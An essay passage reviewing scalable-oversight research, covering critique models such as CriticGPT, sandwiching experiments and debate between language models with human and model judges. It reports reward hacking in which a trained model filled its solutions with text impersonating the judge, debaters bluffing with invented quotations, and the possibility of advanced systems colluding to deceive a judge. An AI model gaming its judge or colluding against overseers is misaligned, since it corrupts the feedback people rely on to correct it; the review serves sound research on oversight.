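A sceptic could describe all of this as ordinary product research. Companies want models that write good summaries, and these runs produced them. In its post on the 2020 run, OpenAI wrote that its short-term aim was to test whether human feedback could improve its models' performance on useful tasks. Wu and colleagues reported the best results to date on a public test of book summaries. Outside OpenAI, Böhm and colleagues also trained a summariser in 2019 on a reward learned from human ratings, though they had ratings of only about 2,500 summaries. OpenAI later used much the same loop for InstructGPT, a commercial model.

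Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy took up this objection in March 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). She argued that researchers should practise on models that already know more than some of their users, for example about medicine, and work out how to get the full benefit of that knowledge. She named the 2020 summaries as the nearest existing example. She answered the charge that this is "suspiciously close to just profit-maximizing" by saying that the work only partly overlaps with commercial interests. In her view, most commercial projects work hard towards a result that was never much in doubt, whereas good alignment work should surprise people who know the limits of machine learning. She also thought it reasonably likely that without Christiano, who led the 2020 run because he was worried about long-term risks, nobody would have published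 a human feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so.

The estimate of a year is a guess about what other people would have done, and the work of Böhm and colleagues suggests that someone else would have developed the technique. The estimate also supports both sides of the argument, because if the run brought the technique forward by a year, it brought forward the commercial benefits too.

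The methods provide a better argument. Amplification with a reward model and recursive reward modelling both contain this loop, so a team that cannot get reliable judgments on Reddit posts has no chance of getting them when a model assists the labellers. The runs exposed faults that any such method has to deal with, including labellers who take shortcuts, reward models that become unreliable when a policy is optimised hard against them, and errors that carry over from one layer to the next. These faults are still relevant to oversight even though a product team would also want to know about them.

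In the discussion of her post, Cotra set a stricter standard, which requires the model to be capable of outperforming its trainers' evaluations and not just their own attempts at the task. She knew of no published work that met this standard, and the training run on books six months later did not meet it either.

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) nevertheless presented the book run as the "first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques". The paper's framing and its authors' track records support that description better than the experiment's design does. GPT-3 could not read a whole book, so a team that cared only about summaries would also have had to cut books into pieces, and it would have had the same reason to save labellers 12 hours of reading. An interest in summaries and an interest in oversight would lead to different experiments only on tasks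 that a model can already do in one go, where a team interested in oversight would still have a reason to develop ways of helping the judge.

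## Experiments in which models help people evaluate

From 2022 on, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic measured how much a language model can improve a person's judgment. In the basic experiment, some people judge a set of outputs alone, others judge similar outputs with a model's help, and the researchers compare the results. They also need an independent way to tell which judgments are right, because people can like the help and still be wrong. The experiments usually end without training a model on the improved judgments, the step that all three proposals of 2018 lead up to.

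### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries. Each summary covered one topic in a short text, such as the setting of a story. One summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game. Three of the seven authors had worked on the book summaries, and William Saunders had been the first author of Ought's report on its film-review experiment.

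Labellers wrote about 15,000 critiques of such summaries for the model to imitate. The same model also learned to write the summaries and to estimate whether a summary has a flaw and whether a critique is helpful. The critic therefore had access to whatever the summariser had learned.

In the test, labellers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These labellers found about 50% more flaws than those without critiques and took hardly any longer. They found fault with 78% of the summaries the model had written and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, while labellers without critiques found fault with 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6.

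To test whether labellers were simply accepting bad criticism, the researchers had some labellers write deliberately misleading summaries and note the flaw they had hidden. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it, so even with help they missed it more often than they found it. The writers judged about the same share of critiques valid in both groups (71% with help, 73% without), so the help didn't make labellers accept a larger share of bad criticism. Most of the extra flaws found with help were minor, though.

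The labellers could do this task alone in ten minutes or less, so the model mainly made them more careful. That is progress on the cost of evaluation, but weaker evidence of progress on tasks that are too difficult for people to evaluate alone.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help labellers choose the better of two answers, which is the judgment RLHF uses. Critiques written by people made these choices measurably more accurate, but the gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. They dropped this design because it needed far more labelling.

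Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. This is encouraging, since a critic has to improve along with the model it criticises. They saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

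Someone may know how to smile well for a photograph and yet be unable to explain why another smile looks fake. Most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to justify the verdict. On the other hand, it is easier to criticise a poor plot than to write a good story. Saunders and colleagues used these examples to separate three abilities: generating an answer, discriminating between good and bad answers, and critiquing, which means explaining a flaw to a person. They measured all three on one scale:

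1. **Generating.** The model writes one answer, and the researchers record the average quality.
2. **Discriminating.** The model writes two answers and keeps the one that it rates as less likely to be flawed.
3. **Critiquing.** The model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and keeps the answer with the less serious flaw.

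If the second procedure selects better answers than the third, the model has detected flaws that its critiques do not convey. This gap appeared for summaries and was about as wide for large models as for small ones. It also appeared in a logic puzzle, but the third procedure did better on addition and a reading-comprehension test.

A lasting gap would be a problem for our judge who has not read the novel. Suppose the model rates the summary with the false ending as probably flawed, but its critique only mentions a clumsy sentence. The judge marks the summary down for the sentence, not the ending. A summariser trained on her ratings will learn to fix its style and keep inventing endings.

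The measurement is rough. A model may rate an answer as flawed because it recognises the style of a careless labeller, in which case the rating isn't based on a specific flaw that a critique could describe. The critiquing procedure also has an advantage, because a person filters out the model's bad guesses.

### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* as a way to study tasks beyond the judge's ability. In one of her examples, expert programmers train a model to solve small coding puzzles. People who can't code then try to train it equally well, using any help they can get from models but none from the experts. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, which explains the name. In her other examples, laypeople supervise a model that answers questions about economics or physics, and people who speak only one of the two languages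 supervise translation.

One commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* thought the problem was centuries old and still unsolved. In the commenter's example, a business owner who doesn't know the law relies on a lawyer who doesn't know what she wants from a contract, and together they usually produce a worse contract than she would if she knew the law herself.

Cotra advised against presenting this work as a test of Christiano's ideas. She thought that few people understood those ideas well enough to design experiments around them, and that the ideas might look quite different in a year or two. She also wanted to attract researchers who did not believe in them. Yet most of the help she suggested came from the earlier proposals: splitting the problem among many people, training models to assist the judges, and having models explain themselves, which she thought might count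 as debate. A commenter from OpenAI wrote that the post resembled the company's own work, "largely thanks to Paul's influence". Sandwiching therefore kept the problem posed in 2018 but made the three solutions optional.

### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simplified version of sandwiching. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, the story questions from the New York debate studies, and gave participants five minutes per question. The model had 52 billion parameters and often made mistakes.

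| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants developed their own tactics. For exam questions, they asked the model for individual facts before asking for its answer, or restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see if the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

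Only five people worked on each task, and the researchers excluded the best one from each group because that person did better alone than the model did. Unlike real overseers, participants also learned the correct answer after every question. They were often confidently wrong. When the four remaining participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

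Bowman and colleagues called chatting with the model "a trivial baseline strategy for scalable oversight" that better methods would have to beat, and hoped that others would test debate and recursive reward modelling in the same way. Their paper therefore fits the proposals of 2018, but its result is poor evidence for them, because a chat has no equivalent of debate's second debater to make honest help win out, and this assistant had no incentive to deceive anyone. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that debate would be a harder and more realistic test, because one side has to argue for a wrong answer.

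### Overseeing or deferring?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the Anthropic data and found that participants were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly when they had more than one exchange with the model. Part of the gain may have come from participants simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model.

A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guess among four options on the rest. They will score about 57%, as the participants did. If they copy the model instead of guessing, and it is right on 57% of those questions, they will score

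43% + 57% × 57% ≈ 75%.

This is the accuracy that Bowman and colleagues observed. The match may be partly luck, since participants averaged about 11 turns of conversation per exam question and can't all have been copying. The same calculation for the stories gives 72%, below the actual 77%, so checking the text probably made people more accurate. But where copying explains the gain, that gain will shrink as models come to know everything their overseers know.

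Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, with questions that laypeople were unlikely to be able to answer. The model was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was usually right. In the first experiment, 192 people questioned the model about four problems each. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong.

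In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent up to about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them received the model's suggestions for what to check, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

These results fit the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. People working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to beat both partners when the person was better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for, teams tended to do worse than the AI alone.

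### Bugs in code

OpenAI's next critique model, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it from a GPT-4 model as follows:

1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug and describes it. She checks that the current critic misses the bug at least once in three tries.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the altered code, and the contractor ranks them.
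3. The critic trains on these rankings by RLHF, as recursive reward modelling prescribes for an assistant.

Because of the inserted bugs, the contractors knew one flaw that a good critique had to mention. Without these bugs, they agreed less about which critiques were better, and critics trained on their rankings performed much worse.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted files from a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out the mistake and suggested a safer check.

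CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and took about 50 minutes per review. Contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, and 63% of the time for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. A person had already caught each of ChatGPT's own bugs, so they were probably easier for people to find.

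The model also reported more nonexistent and trivial bugs than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, they wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than the model's, so their main contribution was to remove its mistakes.

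McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that a labeller had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second person gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. This comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% counts only examples where the critic reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a separate set of repeat ratings.

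They did not test whether ratings made with critiques produce a better model, because they considered separate training runs with and without critiques too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic with consistent biases could pass them on to the labellers and make the training worse.

### What became of critique models

The finding that models catch flaws that people miss has held up well. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes the automatic reviewer that checks every change to the company's own code. It reports that CriticGPT shaped the team's methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer, while the new reviewer can read a whole code base and run programs. By October 2025, the new reviewer was handling more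 than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

The reviewer's designers gave up some thoroughness to avoid false alarms. In their view, a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 18 minutes on average (36 − 10 − 8), while one with a 20% chance loses 14. If the reviewer raises too many false alarms, programmers will stop using it.

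Trębacz and colleagues keep this reviewer separate from the automated checks used to train code-writing models. False alarms are tolerable in those checks, which can also use information about the task that a reviewer of real code does not have. Recursive reward modelling would combine the two, whereas OpenAI has one tool that helps people and a separate training signal from automated checks. Maja Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, nevertheless presents the reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice" in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

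Researchers have also applied the label to work without a human judge. McAleese and colleagues distinguished scalable oversight, which improves a human judge, from self-correction, which uses critiques to improve a model's answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has "scalable oversight" in its subtitle but studies how critiques from weaker models improve a stronger model's answers. It found that good critiques helped and that poor ones weakened the effect.

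It is less clear that critiques make people better judges than that critics find flaws. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but if a shared critique pulls everyone towards the same verdict, asking more people will not correct its mistakes.

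### One move of a debate

Critiques are arguably the 2018 programme in simplified form. Saunders and colleagues derived their method from amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. They described their main experiment as a way to reduce the risk of a two-step version of recursive reward modelling, and also linked it to the proofs about debate. An answer is good if no critique of it convinces the judge. This condition has the same form as the one for Alice to win a debate with one objection.

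"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" also tested the step that Irving had planned in 2019, in which a model argues against an answer and a person judges the objection. The researchers simulated this debate by having their model rate its own critiques, then checked how well it could tell honest summaries from misleading ones. The model did better when it directly estimated whether a summary was flawed, no matter how many critiques it could choose from. The researchers concluded that a simple two-step debate would probably work less well than ordinary RLHF on this task, though not necessarily with larger models or harder tasks. This negative result, reported in an appendix, is better evidence of continuity than a citation would be, because the researchers were testing a prediction of the original programme.

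The argument that these experiments had a different and weaker aim rests on two things they left out. First, nobody answers the critic's objections, as someone would answer Bob's in a full debate, so the judge has to decide alone whether they are valid. Second, none of these experiments with human judges trained a model on the improved ratings, so they could not show whether the critic would still help once a model learned to exploit what the critic misses. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged both limits. They called critique only the first step of recursive reward modelling and thought it might be much weaker than debate.

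The case for a break seems stronger for the code reviewer than for the research that preceded it. Saunders and colleagues listed training on assisted judgments and building critics of critics as next steps, and CriticGPT was a better assistant for that plan. The code reviewer's success is instead measured by whether programmers find its comments worth acting on.

If this counts as a break, it came well after 2019–2020. In March 2021, Cotra still thought models might be too weak to give human judges meaningful help. Saunders and colleagues wrote in 2022 that models had only recently become large enough to critique realistic work. Before then, researchers could not have run these experiments under any programme.

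## Debates between language models

In the critique experiments, the judge saw objections but no replies to them. In a full debate, a model has to attack one answer and defend another. Researchers have had language models do both since 2023, but a simpler version, in which models competed only by choosing quotations, predates GPT-3.

### Quotations without arguments

In September 2019, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues applied something like OpenAI's pixel game to text in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. (Ethan Perez also led the 2020 experiment on splitting questions.) They used reading exams for Chinese students of English, in which each question about a passage has four possible answers. The judge was a version of BERT, a small language model from Google, trained to answer such questions. Each answer had its own "evidence agent", which looked for the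 sentence in the passage that would most raise the judge's probability for that answer. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge, while others learned to predict the judge's reaction without being given the correct answers.

People then saw a question with a single sentence that an agent had picked. They chose the best agent's answer 42% of the time, compared with 25% when they saw no sentence. Sentences that other people had picked for the same purpose did no better.

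| | Agent's answer is right | Agent's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People choose it without any sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| People choose it after seeing the agent's sentence | 74.6% | 31.1% |

These results give modest support to the claim that lying is harder than telling the truth. A well-chosen quotation added 22 percentage points to a right answer and 15 to a wrong one. The advantage of truth looks larger in the second row because people could often guess the right answer anyway, as the first row shows.

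People who read only the sentences that the competing agents selected, about a fifth of the passage, got up to 73% of the exam questions right, compared with 82% for people who read the whole passage. Sentences that a person had selected without favouring any answer worked just as well. Perez and colleagues cited the 2018 debate paper and wrote that finding evidence in this way can be seen as a form of debate.

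### Two copies and a judge

The later experiments added arguments. Most use the set-up of Michael and colleagues' student debates, in which the judge cannot read the story but sees verified quotations from it, except that two copies of a language model replace the students. The copies usually write at the same time, so neither can reply to the other until the next round.

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael give an example in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a debate about why a family in a science fiction story is travelling together. The first debater has to argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the second that they hope to make money. The first quotes Reba, who looks forward to "a good-sized community" and to having as many babies as they want. The second quotes Grampa, who boasts of having made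 a hundred million dollars and calls his relatives vultures. Both debaters claim that the story states their answer explicitly.

In the second round, the first debater replies that Grampa is only voicing a personal grievance. The second replies that Reba is talking about having children and that nothing in the story suggests a religious motive. It also quotes Grampa's complaint about "these '23 models" as evidence that the family regrets an investment in its vehicle.

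A reader who doesn't know the story is in the same position as the judge. Both main quotations are genuine, but neither gives the family's reason for travelling. Reba's quotation is at least about life at the destination, whereas Grampa already has his fortune, and his complaint about the vehicle has little to do with making money. A careful judge would probably lean towards the first answer, even though she has seen no evidence of missionaries. Checking the quotations prevents debaters from inventing evidence, but they can still exaggerate what it proves.

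Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, in which the speaker never sees an opposing argument:

| What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser, who defends the wrong answer half the time | 68% |
| One adviser for each answer, heard separately, with the judge's two scores averaged | 72% |
| One adviser for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

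Debate gains nine points over the usual baseline in the first row and two points over a pair of independent advisers side by side. Most of the benefit therefore came from hearing a case for each answer. The replies added little, although Irving and colleagues expected debate to favour the truth because debaters could refute each other.

### Persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo debate the same kind of question for three rounds. The model wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The human judges were 21 paid annotators selected for agreeing with each other and explaining their verdicts well.

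| | Model as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Full text of the story | about 93% | at least 89% (estimate from an earlier study) |

These are strong results. People who had never seen a story came close to the estimated accuracy of people who had read it, with help from debaters, one of whom always argued for a wrong answer. In 2023, GPT-4 debaters had shown no advantage over GPT-4 consultants. Khan and colleagues worked much harder on their debaters' instructions and selected which speeches to use, which may explain the difference.

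They also varied the debaters' skill by using four models and different amounts of selection. More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. All the debaters were more convincing when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their skill. This is what one would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

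Another possible explanation is that the models were bad at lying, because the companies that made them had trained them to be honest. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters with the wrong answer often conceded. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) similarly found that models argue better for positions they already hold. A model that had learned to deceive might not have this handicap, and Khan and colleagues left open whether debate would work with one.

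Their model judges also had faults that a debater could exploit. They favoured longer speeches, and their verdicts depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was still more than 98% in about a quarter of the cases in which swapping the answers reversed its verdict.

### What hiding the text can and cannot test

Hiding the story from the judge is a simple way to give debaters an advantage while keeping an answer key. It is a good model of our judge who has not read the novel, but who can understand the decisive passage when a debater shows it to her. It also resembles the position of a manager with no time to read a long report.

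Debates in which the debaters quote from a text hidden from the judge are a poor model of cases where the judge has all the evidence and still can't follow the reasoning. Judges had that difficulty in OpenAI's physics debates, where there was nothing to quote. A model may also know things from its training that it can't trace to a particular source.

Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when debaters could quote and argue, and least accurate when debaters could only argue. Adding arguments to quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. Quotations alone also gave the highest accuracy in the New York study of 2022. Without quotations that the judge can trust, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

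*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks with and without a text hidden from the judge. The nine tasks included mathematics, logic, science, and questions about stories and images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Four models, three of them weaker than the debaters, judged the text tasks.

Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the text was hidden, it also beat direct answering, where the judge simply answers the question without help, except with the weakest judge. But judges did better still when they read the text themselves. When nothing was hidden, the results on text questions depended on the judge:

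| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

The weakest judge may have been unable to use the arguments. The strongest had no gap to close, so we can learn little about oversight from its result. The two judges in the middle improved slightly or not at all. Kenton and colleagues suggested that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates, and that judges might improve with practice. These results are still much weaker than the 28-point gain over direct answering that Khan's team reported for model judges. The obvious reason is that these debates had no hidden story to reveal.

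### An adviser who may choose

A judge who believes everything she hears will be right 50% of the time in standard consultancy, where half the advice is wrong by design. If the adviser may instead defend the answer it thinks is correct, and it is right 84% of the time, her accuracy will rise to 84% without any improvement in her judgement. If she were right 75% of the time in debates, debate would look better than the first form of consultancy but worse than the second.

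Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time on the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues used such choices to compare "open consultancy", where an adviser defends the answer it chose, with "open debate", where one debater defends its chosen answer and another has to oppose it. In this comparison, debate no longer had an advantage. On tasks where a text was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

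But total accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure if the verdicts are used to train models. In open consultancy, judges mostly agreed with the adviser whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Rewarding a model for its mistakes teaches it to repeat them, so catching more mistakes may be worth rejecting some right answers.

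In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model solve a programming or logic problem and argue for its solution, and a critic decided for itself whether to agree. The judge could see the problem and the solution. The researchers compared this setup with the same solver arguing without a critic. They measured how well judges recognised correct and incorrect solutions, giving the two equal weight.

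Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Neither was true of the other two pairs. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, especially since the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

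Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so this form of debate worked much like the critique models of 2022 and 2024. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues simulated a two-step debate of this kind, and it did worse than letting the model rate the answer directly. Better critics are one plausible reason for the change, though the tasks also differed.

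### How debate scales with the gap

If debate is to supervise ever stronger systems, it matters how quickly judges fall behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's choices between chatbots' answers. They then gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater trying to mislead the judge. The predicted chance that the judge wins is

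1 / (1 + 10^((debater's rating − judge's rating) / 400)).

With equal ratings the judge wins half the time. If the debater's rating is 400 points higher, the judge wins one time in eleven.

A 400-point gap in general ability need not produce an equal gap in debate skill. On questions about common misconceptions, generally stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. They found a similar pattern on story questions and logic puzzles, but on a set of yes-or-no reading questions neither skill changed much with general ability.

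They used these ratings to calculate what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised the next, and so on, as in recursive reward modelling. The oversight works only if every step succeeds. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games they studied, which included finding hidden flaws in code and stopping a simulated AI from escaping.

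Debate's lead is partly due to the rules. In the set-up that Engels and colleagues adapted from Kenton's team, each question has two answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. A success rate of 51.7% is barely better than chance, and far below the safety standards for aircraft and nuclear reactors that inspired the study. The calculation also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

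### People as judges of stronger models

Using models as judges costs less than recruiting people, but people bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as how well different masks block particles, before and after hearing from GPT-4o.

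Debates raised judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%. After consultancies it was 60%, slightly lower than before. When the adviser in a consultancy argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49% of them were still right at the end. Judges with mainstream views did 15 points better with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

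*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the situation debate is meant for. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the judges were people without expertise, and there was no hidden text. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers recruited 507 people, and each judged only one case.

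Judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell from 51% to 49% after a consultancy. The rise is less impressive than it looks because the judges in the debate group started below chance, and guessing at random would have raised their accuracy to 50%. An accuracy of 58% would also make a poor training signal, since about two in five verdicts would reward the wrong side. Accuracy reached 65% when the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones.

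Model judges started from a much higher level of accuracy, and debate had mixed effects on them. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate after debates than the people themselves. Results from model judges therefore can't simply be applied to people, in either direction.

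### Training the debaters

Although the 2018 proposal was a training method, all the results since Arnesen and colleagues' comparison come from models that had not been trained to win debates. Selecting the most persuasive of 16 speeches imitates some effects of training, but the model learns nothing from it.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt by Anthropic, in which versions of Claude 2 debated about stories hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote a single speech without seeing its opponent's, because models in the company's earlier experiments had failed to engage with each other and had not been coherent enough to sustain several rounds. After each debate, the two speeches received opposite rewards, whose size depended on how strongly the judge preferred one answer. The judge was trained on the correct answers.

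The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the accuracy of a judge given no speeches stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement shows that the judge learned to judge better. Stronger debaters did not clearly make it more accurate.

In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters while keeping the judge fixed. The debater was a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo. They had first tuned the judge on human verdicts because, before tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time. For each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's side at the end of the debate.

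Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points, although they were never told which answers were correct. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants repeated themselves more, and the arguments that worked on their own judge carried over less well to another model.

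Both of these studies measured whether a judge of debates picks the right answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured whether the trained model's own answers get better, which is closer to the original aim. ("RLAIF" is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLHF with a model in place of the human judge.) Their training loop at Google DeepMind works like this:

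1. A model in the role of Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The same model, in the role of Bob, criticises the solution.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
4. Training adjusts the model in both roles. The judge never changes.

In the baseline, which used the same training without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, much as in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation run.

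With Bob, the judge remained about as reliable as at the start for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off without collapsing. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The stability is worth more than the two extra points. On tasks without an answer key, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop the training there.

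The success depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless researchers restrict them. They capped critiques at 50 to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. By their account, accuracy rose in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues the same year, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

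Another test gives some support for the later rounds of debate. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting short its reasoning, Bob often bluffed and invented quotations. Letting Alice reply kept the judge more reliable and her own answers more accurate. The replies improved the verdicts even though they were full of capital letters and accusations, and fell short of the kind of debate people had hoped for.

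Mathematics is a convenient test because researchers can check the answers. It is still unknown whether Bob would protect a judge of research plans or moral questions, where a false objection may be much harder to expose. The judge was also a model from the same family as the debaters, so it may share blind spots with them that a human judge would not have. It may also lack some blind spots that are common in humans.

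### Dating the turn in debate research

Since 2018, debate has kept the same basic form, in which two opponents argue before a judge who knows or understands less than they do, and one of them wins. The judge's task, however, has changed in an important way. In the original design, the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge has to check only one small point, and the proofs depend on this narrowing. Researchers at Anthropic and New York University drew up the agenda that Radhakrishnan followed, in which the judge weighs the whole exchange. They expected this to be less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take vast resources to settle and that others might be impossible. Khan and colleagues also noted that the 2018 protocol was stricter than theirs. Their success is evidence that hearing two sides helps, but it is little evidence about whether a judge can settle a very long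 argument by checking one step.

Debate research moved from human debaters to language models in 2023 and 2024, not in 2019–2020, and the move followed Irving's 2019 plan. BERT could choose quotations before GPT-3 existed, but for three years after GPT-3 the serious debaters were still people. Anthropic's failed early attempts suggest that this was because models could write fluent text before they could sustain an argument against an opponent.

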